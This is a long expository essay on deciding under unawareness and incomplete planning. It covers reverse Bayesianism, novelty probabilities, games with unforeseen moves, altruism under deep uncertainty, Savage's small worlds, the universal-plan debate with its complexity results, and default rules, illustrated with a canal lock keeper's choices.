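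### Making room for a new possibility

Once someone thinks of a new possibility, they have to fit it in among their old beliefs. The economist George Shackle saw this as a difficulty for probability theory. If a person has divided all their confidence among five hypotheses and then discovers a sixth, they have to take some confidence away from the first five to give any to the sixth.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, which they call reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. Suppose the keeper gives a false alarm a probability of 0.6 and a real fault 0.4, and then thinks of a diver. If the diver gets 0.1, the old probabilities shrink to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so a false alarm is still one and a half times as likely as a real fault.

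With the original probabilities, opening the sluice and leaving it shut were both worth 60. In the new calculation, the old states contribute 54 to each option, so the choice depends entirely on the diver. If there is a diver below, opening might have a utility of −1,000 while leaving the sluice shut still has 60. Opening is then worth 54 − 100 = −46, and leaving it shut is worth 54 + 6 = 60. Unlike "something else", "a diver" is specific enough for the keeper to evaluate the consequences. The rule includes no reason to give the diver a probability of 0.1 rather than 0.01.

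The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson offer a counterexample to reverse Bayesianism. You see your partner, who claimed to be working late, go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are probably having an affair rather than just being friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which had not occurred to you. It seems reasonable to become less confident that they are having an affair, relative to their being just friends, but reverse Bayesianism says the ratio of these two probabilities should stay the same.

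To use invented numbers, suppose that before the visit you thought there was a 5% chance of an affair, and that a secret visit had a probability of 0.5 if there was an affair and 0.01 if they were just friends. After the visit, the odds of an affair are 0.05 × 0.5 to 0.95 × 0.01, which makes an affair about 72% likely. Once you think of the party, you realise that friends make secret visits more often than you had assumed. If the probability of a secret visit between friends is 0.05 instead of 0.01, the chance of an affair falls to about 34%.

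A defender of reverse Bayesianism could apply the rule to your opinions before the visit. The odds of an affair were then 1 to 19, and thinking of parties doesn't change them. But you would then have to remember what you believed before you saw anything and reconsider the evidence. Rescaling your current beliefs instead gives the wrong result if the new possibility affects how well the old ones explain what you have seen.

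*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) extends the usual rule for updating probabilities to cases where someone becomes aware of a possibility and learns something about it at the same time. Suppose a patient thinks the probability that she has disease A is 1/2, and that B and C are each 1/4. Her doctor then explains that C has two variants and that tests have ruled one out. The extended rule first divides C's probability between the variants, say 1/8 each, then removes the excluded one and rescales the rest to 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A is still twice as likely as B, but is now four times as likely as C instead of twice.

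Under this rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities can change only if the evidence excludes part of one of them. The remark about the party excludes nothing, so the rule doesn't justify the change in the surprise-party case. But if the evidence neither contains nor is contained in any of the old possibilities, the rule barely constrains what the agent believes. The agent's probabilities may change in any way, except that anything that had probability zero must stay at zero. Piermont compares learning such evidence to a paradigm shift.

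### Expecting surprises

People often know that they have overlooked something without knowing what it is. In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2022) shows how they could still assign a probability to a surprise, without describing it, by counting how often new things have turned up in the past.

After T observations, of which k were new when they occurred, one rule gives the probability that the next will be new as

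(αk + θ) / (T + θ),

and the probability that it will be something already seen n times as

(n − α) / (T + θ).

Here θ reflects how strongly the agent expected novelty at the start, and α reflects how much past surprises raise the chance of further ones. Suppose the keeper has recorded 20 breakdowns with six different causes. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the chance that the next breakdown will have a new cause is (3 + 1)/21, or about 19%. A cause recorded eight times has a chance of 7.5/21, or about 36%. With α = 0 and θ still 1, this is the rule Augustus De Morgan proposed in the nineteenth century, and the chance of a new cause is 1/21, or about 5%.

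Schipper proves that this rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism and shows which preferences between bets correspond to it. The rule assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which is reasonable if the same old machinery keeps breaking down, but not if the company has just replaced it. The rule also supplies only the probability q of "something else", so the utilities a and b are still missing.

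Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, fill this gap with a single number. Their agent has beliefs about what causes what, and can revise them after seeing what its actions lead to. The agent may also suspect that all the causal models it has considered are wrong. If ξ(a) is the probability that action a will lead to something the agent can't explain, the value of the action is

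ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (expected value of a under the models the agent has considered).

The number v* is the agent's best guess at the value of learning something unforeseeable. It can be positive if discoveries tend to be useful, or negative if they tend to be disasters.

One example is the story of a colonial governor in India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. He expected people to hunt snakes, but they also bred them for the reward, and many escaped. In the paper's figures, the governor expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. He never asks whether he has missed something, so he offers the bounty and gets −5.

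Suppose the governor had looked only one period ahead, given the bounty a 0.2 chance of leading to a surprise, and expected no surprise without it. With v* at −5, the bounty would be worth 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × (−1) = −1.8, slightly better than the −2 he expected without it. With v* at −10, it would be worth −2.8, so he should not offer it, and he could reach that decision without imagining a snake farm.

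This gives the catch-all state a consequence, but the reasons for the choice are only as good as the reasons for v*. Because the formula uses the same v* for every action, a governor who thinks bounties usually bring worse surprises than wells do can express this only by changing the probabilities. Someone with a long record of past surprises might have grounds for choosing a value, but surprises with canals are weak evidence about surprises with snakes.

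In the same model, the agent has a set of beliefs ready for every possible observation, including those it considers impossible. When the cobras multiply, the governor adopts a model that includes breeding. Halpern and colleagues treat these backup beliefs as the theorist's description of how the agent would react, not as something the agent has in mind. The theorist can therefore describe a procedure that covers every observation, even if the agent couldn't have written it down.

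An agent may also never find out what it has missed. A tribe might pray every morning because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as they expect, so they never learn that they are wrong. If they suspected their beliefs were incomplete and valued discovery highly enough, they might skip the prayer one morning to see what happened.

### Games that players cannot fully see

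Players who are unaware of some moves in a game can't list all the information sets they might reach. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) describes such games with several trees instead of one. The richer trees contain moves that the poorer ones leave out, and a player may believe the game is a poorer tree when it is really a richer one.

The theorist can still define a complete strategy for such a player by looking at every tree. The player can't choose this strategy at the start, because it includes instructions for situations the player has never thought of. Pram and Schipper therefore ask only that a player, on reaching an information set, choose a way of continuing that, as far as the player can then foresee, is at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do. The player still has an answer in every situation that arises, but doesn't need to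 have them all in advance.

The main application is to a buyer who invites bids for a complicated project. A builder may know that digging near a railway station can turn up an unexploded bomb from the Second World War, while the buyer has never thought of this. If the builder says "We may or may not find a bomb", that rules nothing out, so it carries no information in the usual sense, but it can change what the buyer asks for. The buyer can't request information about bombs without first thinking of them, and the builders may prefer to keep quiet.

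Pram and Schipper solve this by letting the builders report their costs in rounds. After each round, a mediator tells everyone about the possibilities that the others have raised, and the builders can revise their reports. When nobody wants to add anything, the lowest bidder gets the project at the second-lowest price. If a single builder was the first to bring the discussion to its final level of awareness, the buyer pays that builder a reward. The buyer can't promise what will happen if there is a bomb, but can promise to choose the most efficient outcome given whatever comes to light.

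Without such rewards, whether builders speak up depends on what the buyer has missed. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who deals with one builder and is unaware of some of the costs the builder might have. If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, a builder with those costs will mention them, because otherwise the buyer won't offer an acceptable contract. If the buyer has overlooked only low costs, no builder will mention them, because doing so would make every builder's price look worse.

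The buyer in this model applies reverse Bayesianism only to the costs that the contractor's decision to speak hasn't ruled out. Francetich and Schipper also don't assume that the players are in equilibrium, because people in a new situation have usually had no chance to form shared expectations about how to behave.

### DiGiovanni's argument about altruism

In 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni published a series of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum arguing that unawareness is a much greater problem for impartial altruists. An impartial altruist wants to do what is best for everyone, however far away or far in the future they live. The argument's main steps are roughly these:

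1. An impartial altruist has to compare options by all of their consequences.
2. Many of the consequences that could matter most are ones that nobody has thought of, or has described only very vaguely.
3. The evidence doesn't support a single estimate of how these consequences affect the comparison, only a wide range of estimates.
4. One option is better than another only if it is better under every estimate in the range.
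5. For most choices between ways of doing good, the range includes estimates that favour each option.
6. Therefore the options are incomparable from an impartial point of view.

The fourth step is close to Bewley's rule for agents who can't settle on one probability. Suppose a donor compares two charities. The effects the donor has thought of favour the first by 100 units, but effects the donor hasn't thought of could shift the difference by anything from −10,000 to 10,000. The total difference then lies between −9,900 and 10,100. An extra 50 units for either charity wouldn't settle the choice, so the donor isn't indifferent.

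Critics object that any act could have vast unforeseen effects, so if DiGiovanni is right, an altruist has no more reason to pull a child out of a canal than to walk past. DiGiovanni answers that the conclusion concerns only what impartial altruism recommends, and that people have other reasons to save the child, such as caring about those close at hand. People can also find out whether their judgments about everyday goals tend to be right, which they cannot do for an act's total effect on the distant future.

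The keeper's catch-all state supports part of this answer. The keeper could ignore "something else" when its probability was below 1/11, because the possible harm was limited and the known advantage was fairly large relative to it. Someone who only wants to keep the towpath dry will often be in that position, but an impartial altruist can't limit the stakes. The answer will not satisfy critics who think impartial concern for others is itself a clear reason to save the child, and who are more certain of this than of any premise about ranges of estimates.

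Another reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. If nobody has any idea whether they favour the first charity or the second, it may seem reasonable to count them as zero and choose the charity with the advantage of 100. DiGiovanni objects that having no idea which way the effects go is not a reason to think they balance. There are often reasons on both sides. Helping a poor region grow richer may lead to more medical research but also to more dangerous weapons, and there is no evidence that these effects are equal.

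Cancellation is most plausible when the situation is symmetrical. A donor who gives to one of two similar villages could accidentally cause a future war, but as far as the donor knows, giving to the other is just as likely to cause one. A choice between two charities that do quite different work doesn't have this symmetry.

Finally, critics argue that the donor has to do something, and that a rough best guess using all the available evidence seems a better basis for a decision than no estimate. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give the donor a reason to believe any particular number. If the evidence fits +40 and −40 equally well, picking +40 is arbitrary, even if the donor calls it a best guess. A strong intuition about the total effect doesn't help either, unless there is some reason to think that such intuitions are reliable.

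A defender of best guesses can answer that the range is arbitrary too. Someone has to choose the limits of −10,000 and 10,000, and a donor who put the unknown effects between −80 and 200 would get a total between 20 and 300, which favours the first charity throughout. But DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't need exact limits, so long as every reasonable range includes estimates on both sides of zero. The critics therefore have to justify a narrower range, or one that leans towards one side, and not just pick a number in the middle.

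## The cost of preparing for every situation

Even an agent that had thought of every possibility would have to work out what to do about each one. Savage thought this was worth doing where it was feasible, because it lets people check their judgments against each other. Where it wasn't feasible, he didn't think his theory applied. Computer scientists later studied a more practical version of the problem, which is how big a machine must be to store an answer for every situation.

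### Savage's consistency check

Savage contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He built his theory on the first, but he admits that nobody could even play chess that way, in a passage his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

The economist Binmore (2017) explains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage's axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent with one another. Most people start from gut feelings, which often conflict. Savage hoped they could find and remove these conflicts by asking in advance what they would believe after each thing they might learn.

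Suppose the canal keeper can lift a hatch and listen to the sluice gear, which either grinds or makes no noise. The keeper's quick guess is that the chance of a real fault is 0.3. After hearing grinding, the keeper would put it at 0.8, and after hearing nothing, at 0.2. The keeper also thinks that grinding is as likely as silence. These guesses conflict, because the last three imply that the chance of a fault is

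0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The keeper could raise the chance of a fault from 0.3 to 0.5, or keep it at 0.3 and lower the chance of hearing grinding to one in six, since 1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × 0.2 = 0.3. With the earlier utilities for high water and a lit lamp, the keeper should open the sluice if the chance of a fault is 0.3, but leave it shut if it is 0.5. The check can therefore change the keeper's choice even if nobody ever lifts the hatch.

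Consistency alone doesn't determine which guess the keeper should change. Binmore stresses that Savage's axioms concern consistency, not accuracy. If one keeper settles on a probability of 0.5 and another on 0.3, both can be consistent, although one may be much better at predicting faults.

Savage followed his own advice. In Paris, the economist Maurice Allais gave him some choices between gambles, and Savage's answers violated his own axioms. Binmore recounts that Savage then revised the answers until they were consistent.

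On Binmore's reading, Savage wanted people to do this for every course of events they might live through. Once all their answers are consistent, every one of them can be derived from a single starting set of probabilities, called a prior, using Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence). The rule just saves people from remembering all their answers.

Many modern Bayesians work in the opposite order, starting with a prior and accepting whatever beliefs the rule then gives them. Beliefs derived this way are automatically consistent, so comparing them with each other can't reveal a bad prior. Binmore's account of Savage is partly a reconstruction, and it relies on a summary of Savage's views that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957. But it explains why someone would want an answer for situations that may never arise.

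Checking every situation takes a long time. With 20 possible yes/no findings, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations to consider. A person who judged one combination a minute, eight hours a day, would need about six years.

### Small and large worlds

Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory where nobody could plan for every situation in advance, and he confined it to what he called small worlds. *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (Binmore, 2007) defines a small world as one where you can always consider every situation before you act, and a large world as one where you can't deal with some situations until they arise.

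A world can be large because possibilities are missing from the agent's list, or because the list is too long to work through. The rules of chess determine every possible position, but no player can examine them all. Binmore remarks in a footnote that a game is a small world almost by definition. That makes sense if "small" means that no possibilities are missing, but it doesn't fit Savage's remark about chess or Binmore's own definition.

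Insisting on consistency may not even be reasonable in a large world. Binmore points out that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap. Physicists would like to remove the contradiction, but for now they keep both theories because each predicts accurately in its own area. Similarly, no one would blame Isaac Newton for not considering that speeds close to that of light don't simply add together.

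Binmore concludes that people have less reason to follow Bayes' rule in a large world. A keeper who has already thought through what grinding would mean has no reason to abandon that conclusion on hearing it. A keeper who never gave it much thought would be foolish not to think again. Both may have a stored answer for grinding, and so satisfy the weak form of the demand, but only the first has examined that answer.

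Someone also has to decide where a small world ends. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) emphasises that people construct their small worlds. He regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares a problem to the one a gambler faces in a game of pure chance, and this comparison may or may not be convincing.

Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, suggests cutting the decision tree short and estimating the value of what lies beyond each cut. Chess programs similarly stop searching and score the position they have reached. Hammond thinks that people who never consider a situation until they reach it switch abruptly from one model to the next.

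In one of his examples, an agency is deciding whether to deepen a village well. It compares the cost of drilling and a stronger pump with the benefits to the village, including the effects on local prices. Then somebody notices that the deeper well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages, so the agency has to decide whether to pay for a groundwater survey first. It also had to decide whether the first analysis was worth doing. An agent that had to analyse every such decision before making it would never start, so at some point it has to act without having established that this is the best time to stop thinking.

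### How many gates a universal plan needs

Savage's problem was the effort of working out all the answers. Even if someone else has already done that work, the agent still has to store the answers and find the right one in time.

In 1987, the computer scientist Marcel Schoppers proposed that robots should carry "universal plans". He imagined a robot stacking toy blocks while a wandering baby sometimes knocked them over or moved them. Schoppers argued that in such an unpredictable place, planning for unexpected events in advance was important.

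In 1989, *AI Magazine* published a debate about universal plans. It opened with Ginsberg's attack on them. *Universal Planning* defined a universal plan as a function from possible situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately. Such a plan therefore has an answer for every possible situation, but the answer can never be to stop and think.

Ginsberg assumes that the agent has n yes/no sensors, that every combination of readings can occur, and that the readings contain all the information needed to choose. The agent can then face 2ⁿ situations. The simplest kind of plan answers one yes/no question in each, such as whether to open the sluice. With two possible answers for each situation, there are 2^(2ⁿ) such plans. With the keeper's three instruments, there are 2⁸ = 256. A fourth instrument would raise the number to 65,536, and a fifth to more than four billion, because each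 new instrument squares it.

Now suppose an engineer wants to build the plan as a circuit of g gates, each of which turns two yes/no signals into one. A gate can receive four different pairs of signals and answer yes or no to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 types of gate. Each of a gate's two inputs comes from one of the n sensors or one of the g gates, and so does the circuit's output. The number of different circuits is therefore at most

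16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹.

There can't be a circuit for every plan unless this number is at least 2^(2ⁿ). Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the condition into

4g + (2g + 1) × log₂(g + n) ≥ 2ⁿ.

The table gives the value of g at which the two sides are equal.

| Sensors | Situations | Gates | Situations per gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 62 | 16 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 31,000 | 34 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 20.4 million | 53 |

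Small circuits can express only a tiny fraction of the possible plans. With ten sensors, there are 2^1,024 possible plans, and circuits with 50 gates can express at most about 2^797 of them, which is fewer than one in 10⁶⁸.

Ginsberg describes the number of gates as "on the order of 2ⁿ", which is a little too high. As the last column shows, the bound becomes a smaller fraction of the number of situations as sensors are added, and for large n it is close to 2ⁿ/(2n). Schoppers (1994) later calculated in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* that the average plan for w situations grows in proportion to w/log w, which is 2ⁿ/n if all 2ⁿ combinations of readings are possible. Ginsberg's formula gives a lower figure partly because it counts the same circuit many times, once for each way of numbering its gates.

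The correction makes little difference to the argument, because each extra sensor still nearly doubles the size of the circuit. Chips now have tens of billions of transistors, so a plan for 30 sensors would be easy to store. With 60 sensors, the bound is about 10¹⁶ gates.

The count is about typical plans, but the plan somebody needs may not be typical. The plan "Never open the sluice" requires almost no circuitry, however many sensors there are. Ginsberg therefore has to show that useful plans are as irregular as typical ones.

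He offers two examples. In chess, moving one piece one square can change which move is best, so there may be no compact rule that covers many positions. In the example of the baby and the blocks, a person whose first block kept moving might carry both blocks to the spot together, or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best response depends on where the baby is and even whose baby it is, since people can discipline their own more effectively than someone else's.

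Ginsberg thinks approximate plans don't solve the problem either. A robot could save some circuitry by moving 1.5 inches where 1.6 would be ideal. But the figures in the table are for a circuit that only decides whether to act, so it has no such details to leave out.

Ginsberg also saw that the count might seem to show that no computer can plan, since a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates. He answered that people manage to figure out what to do, and that a machine could perhaps copy their methods, as long as the world is reasonably predictable. He admitted that this was an intuition and that the argument was delicate.

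### Fruitcake

In Ginsberg's test case, an agent has to stack nine blocks, each with one letter, to spell "fruitcake". There are 9! = 362,880 ways to stack them in one tower, and about 4.6 million arrangements if several towers are allowed. Nils Nilsson had built a universal plan for this task, but Ginsberg was unimpressed because Nilsson had added sensors that reported how much of the word was already in place and which block to move first.

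In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied with Blockhead, a program that copies any tower of lettered blocks. Forty-five blocks can be stacked in more than 10⁵⁶ orders. By Ginsberg's count, a typical plan for that many situations would need about 3 × 10⁵³ gates, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Blockhead's central circuit has 152 gates, and Chapman reports that it acts correctly in every arrangement.

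Blockhead works by moving a few markers around an image of the blocks. It starts at the bottom of the tower it has to copy and looks for another block with the same letter. If other blocks are on top of that one, it puts them on the table one at a time. It then moves the matching block to the new tower, goes up one block in the original, and repeats these steps until it reaches the top.

Blockhead doesn't have to distinguish between most arrangements of the blocks. When it digs out a block with the letter e, it doesn't matter which blocks are on top, because they all go on the table. Chapman's main reply to Ginsberg is that real tasks have this kind of structure. If the counting argument applied to every task, it would also show that vision requires a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and that data processing requires one that grows exponentially with the number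 of records.

His other reply is that agents have memory. Ginsberg's universal plan reacts only to the current readings, but Blockhead may act differently on the same view, depending on where its markers are. Chapman cites work by John Tsotsos on vision, where memory makes a similar difference. Without memory or any limits on what the image might contain, interpreting an image would take exponentially many components. A small amount of memory can make the number of components proportional to the number of pixels.

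Blockhead is therefore not a universal plan by Ginsberg's definition, but it is a total procedure if a situation includes the positions of the markers. Adding memory makes the domain larger, but the procedure can be much smaller because the agent can deal with a complicated scene in several simple steps.

The figure of 152 gates leaves out the visual system, which does much of the computation needed to find a block with a given letter. Chapman's program also read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation instead of processing real images. Someone could object that he had designed convenient sensors, as Nilsson had. Chapman answers that Blockhead's visual operations would be useful for many tasks and resemble those of human vision, except for recognising letters, which colours could replace. Even if the visual system needed thousands of gates for every block, the total would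 be tiny compared with 10⁵³.

In a later paper, Schoppers adds another objection to Ginsberg's count, that sensor readings are rarely independent. Suppose a robot works with nine blocks and has 72 sensors, one for each statement of the form "block X is directly on block Y". The sensors have 2⁷² combinations of readings, or nearly 5 × 10²¹, but only about 4.6 million of them describe a possible arrangement of the blocks.

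Universal plans for stacking blocks are smaller still if their rules can contain variables. The rule "if anything is on the block you need, move the topmost thing to the table" doesn't have to name any blocks. Schoppers found that such plans grow no faster than the cube of the number of blocks, so doubling the number of blocks makes the plan at most about eight times as large.

These replies show that a procedure can cover an astronomical number of situations and still be small, but not that this is possible for most tasks. Neither of Chapman's programs, Blockhead and Pengi, has to make a decision like whether to lock a baby in a bathroom. Chapman calls the fruitcake task trivial and says he wrote Blockhead in a day. He also concedes that Pengi, a more ambitious program that he and Philip Agre built to play a video game, can't detect some kinds of new situation.

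Ginsberg and Chapman agree that an agent can cope only if its world has some regularity. Chapman thinks the agent can use that regularity to react directly, with very little planning. Ginsberg thinks it mainly lets the agent work out an answer when it needs one.

### Stored reactions

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) presents universal plans as a compromise between memory use and response time. A cache is a store of ready-made results. Filling it with reactions to whole classes of situations uses memory but lets the agent respond faster on average. Schoppers thought either extreme was a mistake, and argued for using more memory than Ginsberg would.

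To see how the compromise works, suppose that looking up a reaction takes one second and working one out takes ten minutes. If the cache covers 95% of the occasions that arise, the average response takes

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 601 = 31 seconds.

Covering 99% of occasions reduces the average delay to 7 seconds, and covering all of them reduces it to 1 second. But the last 1% of occasions may be spread over far more situations than the other 99%, so most of the table's entries could go toward saving those 6 seconds. Those entries would be worth adding only if a ten-minute delay in one of those situations would be disastrous, as it could be on a canal with the water rising.

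*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from caches, which specify actions for only some situations and mostly store the results of earlier planning. If Schoppers was defending caches in this sense, he wasn't defending the idea that an agent should have a stored answer for every situation. An agent with a partial cache needs another way to handle the remaining situations, and Ginsberg had already argued that this probably takes most of the effort. Schoppers could reply that the classes of situations in a cache might together cover every situation, but then he would have to show that there are few enough classes to store.

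Ginsberg did not object to planning for all the reasonably likely contingencies, or even the "vaguely likely" ones. An agent that planned only for these would have to plan again when something less likely happened, or accept limits its designers had fixed in advance.

### Plans that are both small and fast

The debate left open whether some natural planning problems have no compact universal plan. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström tightened the definition and then answered the question with a theorem.

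A planning problem here consists of a list of facts that can be true or false, a list of actions and a goal. Each action has conditions that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects on the facts. A universal plan takes the current state and returns one action, then does the same for each new state. It must return only actions whose conditions hold, and must report success exactly when the agent has reached the goal. It can also report that it can't handle a state.

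The theorem concerns plans with three properties:

- **Small:** the plan and the memory it uses are no larger than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, such as its square or its cube.
- **Fast:** the time it takes to choose each action has the same kind of limit.
- **Acceptance-complete:** from every state where the goal is reachable, an agent that follows the plan reaches it after a finite number of steps.

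Jonsson and Bäckström prove that some planning problems have no universal plan with all three properties, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy sorts classes of problems into levels. One of the lower levels is NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Higher levels contain problems with more layers, such as whether you have a move that leaves you with a good answer to every reply. If the hierarchy collapsed, the problems at higher levels would be no harder than those at some lower level. Most computer scientists think it doesn't collapse, but nobody has proved this.

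The third condition is easy to satisfy if the plan only has to be fast. A table can list an action for every state. If 30 yes/no facts describe each state, checking them is enough to find the right entry, but the table has more than a billion entries.

If the plan only has to be small, it can be a short program that searches for a shortest route from the current state to the goal, returns the first step, and repeats the search from the next state. The program can try routes without storing them all, so it needs little memory, but the search may take exponential time.

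The search must find a shortest route. Suppose a keeper's only goal is to open a gate, and there is a light in the hut. Whether the light is on or off, the keeper's planner returns the plan of flipping the switch and then opening the gate. This plan would work if the keeper followed it to the end. But a keeper who consults the planner again after each step will flip the switch forever and never open the gate, even though the procedure has an answer in every state and every answer is the first step of a plan that works.

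### The proof

The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas. A formula consists of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with three variables or negated variables. The problem is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

For each number of variables n, Jonsson and Bäckström construct one planning problem that covers every such formula. Each of the three places in a clause can be filled in 2n ways, so there are at most (2n)³ = 8n³ possible clauses. The agent can set a variable to true or false but can't change it afterwards. It can tick off a clause once one of the clause's three parts is true. The goal is for every possible clause to be ticked.

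The formula determines only the starting state, in which every clause not in the formula is already ticked. For example, with three variables there are 216 possible clauses. If the formula is "(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z)", 214 clauses are ticked at the start. The agent can set z to true and tick the other two, which takes three steps. In general, the agent can reach the goal exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true.

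Suppose this planning problem has a universal plan that is small, fast and acceptance-complete. We can test a formula by setting up its starting state and following the plan. Each action sets a variable or ticks a clause, and the agent can't undo either, so the process ends after at most 8n³ + 2n actions. The plan reaches the goal and signals success if a satisfying assignment exists, and otherwise must eventually signal that it can't continue. This small plan therefore quickly solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables.

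Every problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT, so all of them would have small, fast devices. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already proved that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström used a newer result to show that it would collapse even further.

The proof applies however the plan was found, even if its designers had unlimited time or no algorithm could have produced it. It also applies whatever the plan's format, so Schoppers's variables don't avoid the theorem. Every solution in the proof has at most 8n³ + 2n steps, so the difficulty doesn't come from very long solutions.

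In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a different assumption about 3-SAT, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The refutation doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes only that 3-SAT has no solutions that are both small and fast in the sense above. Time can grow more slowly than exponentially and still outgrow every fixed power of the number of variables. For example, an algorithm that took 2^√n steps for n variables would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 variables it would need about 10³⁰ steps.

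The refutation means a program that works out each step afresh could solve the planning problems in the proof faster than people had expected. It may also make some people a little less confident in other unproved assumptions about 3-SAT, including the one that Jonsson and Bäckström rely on.

### Where a compact plan is still possible

The theorem doesn't rule out small, fast plans for particular kinds of problem. Jonsson and Bäckström point out that such a plan exists whenever a program can find shortest solutions quickly, because the plan can rerun that search at every step. They question whether universal plans are efficient for arbitrary problems, but expect them to have great advantages in rapidly changing environments.

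Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, explain that a universal plan amounts to a store of many ordinary plans, one for each state from which the goal is reachable. Many of these plans share steps, so the store can be much smaller if it doesn't repeat them. Engineers often write a universal plan as an algorithm or a simple state machine instead of a table. If no compact version exists, the plans have too little in common.

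Random choices can help too. Jonsson and colleagues found a restricted class of problems that has small, fast universal plans if the plans can make random choices and completeness is defined to allow for chance. Deciding whether a problem in this class has a solution is still as hard in general as it is for planning problems of any kind. The time limit applies to each choice and not to the number of choices, so a fast plan could still take a very long time to reach the goal. When they compared a planner of this kind with a conventional one, neither was consistently faster.

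How large or slow a universal plan must be also depends on how good its answers have to be. Gupta and Nau (1991) proved in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* that finding the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks is at least as hard as any problem in NP, even if the goal specifies where every block should end up. Jonsson and Bäckström report a related theorem by Bart Selman: unless every problem in NP has small, fast solutions of the kind described above, there is some arrangement of blocks for which no small, fast universal plan always takes the fewest possible moves.

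Blockhead doesn't try to take the fewest moves. When it needs an e, it uses whichever one its visual system finds, even if that block is at the bottom of a heap and another e has nothing on top of it. It still finishes the tower, so it can satisfy even the strong form of the demand without always making the best move. If extra moves do little harm and a slow answer is useless, its designer has a good reason to accept them.

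## Default rules and deciding on the spot

Blockhead is small because Chapman found a pattern in the task of copying towers. When nobody has found such a pattern, a designer can still cover every situation by ending the list of rules with a default, an "otherwise" clause that applies when no other rule does. The default can be a particular action or an instruction to stop and think.

### One line for everything else

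Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, describes robot programs that consist of rules in order of priority. The robot checks the list from the top and acts on the first rule whose condition holds. A program for driving to a chosen place has three rules:

1. If you are at the place, do nothing.
2. If you are facing the place, move forward.
3. Otherwise, rotate.

At least one of these conditions always holds, so the list is complete in Jaffe and Leveson's sense. Ending the list with a default rule would also make it complete, even if the default action were harmful. Nilsson therefore adds a second requirement, that each action should normally bring about the condition of a rule higher in the list. Rotating eventually leaves the robot facing the place, and moving forward then gets it there. A list with both properties always reaches its goal if the robot's sensors and motors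 make no errors.

The instruction "Close the gates and call the engineer" works in a similar way. It turns an unfamiliar situation into a familiar one, in which the gates are shut and someone who knows the machinery is coming. Bewley's rule of keeping the status quo is also a default, but it only keeps the agent where it is.

### What a default is worth

Suppose the lock keeper's sheet has no line for a certain reading. If the reading comes up and the keeper improvises, the damage averages 500. Closing the gates and calling the engineer costs 40. A rule for this reading would reduce the cost to 10 but add 1 a night in upkeep, because somebody has to test an extra gauge and regularly drill the keeper.

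| Response | Cost if the reading comes up | Nightly upkeep | Expected nightly cost at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvise | 500 | 0 | 5 |
| Default | 40 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Tailored rule | 10 | 1 | 1.1 |

If p is the nightly chance of the reading, the default and the tailored rule are equally good when 40p = 10p + 1, or p = 1/30, so the tailored rule is worth having only for readings that come up more than about once a month. Without a default, it would be worth having for any reading with a nightly chance above 1 in 490, so one good default makes many special rules not worth having.

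A single default saves more as the number of gaps grows. When each of the keeper's three instruments could also be dead, the sheet had 21 gaps. If each of those readings comes up one night in a thousand and the costs are the same, 21 tailored rules cost about 21.2 a night, almost all of it upkeep, while a single default costs 0.84.

These results depend on the default being a good one. Suppose the engineer's telephone is out of order and the water rises behind the closed gates until it floods the cottages, at a cost of 800. At a 1% chance, the default has an expected cost of 8 a night, and the keeper would do better to improvise. At the same chance, a default that costs more than 110 is worse than the tailored rule, and one that costs more than 500 is worse than having no default.

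A default can also work well on most nights and terribly on a few. Suppose closing the gates causes a loss of 40 nine times out of ten, but a loss of 2,000 the tenth time because somebody is in the chamber. The average loss is 236, which is still better than improvising but now worse than using a tailored rule.

### Thinking as an action

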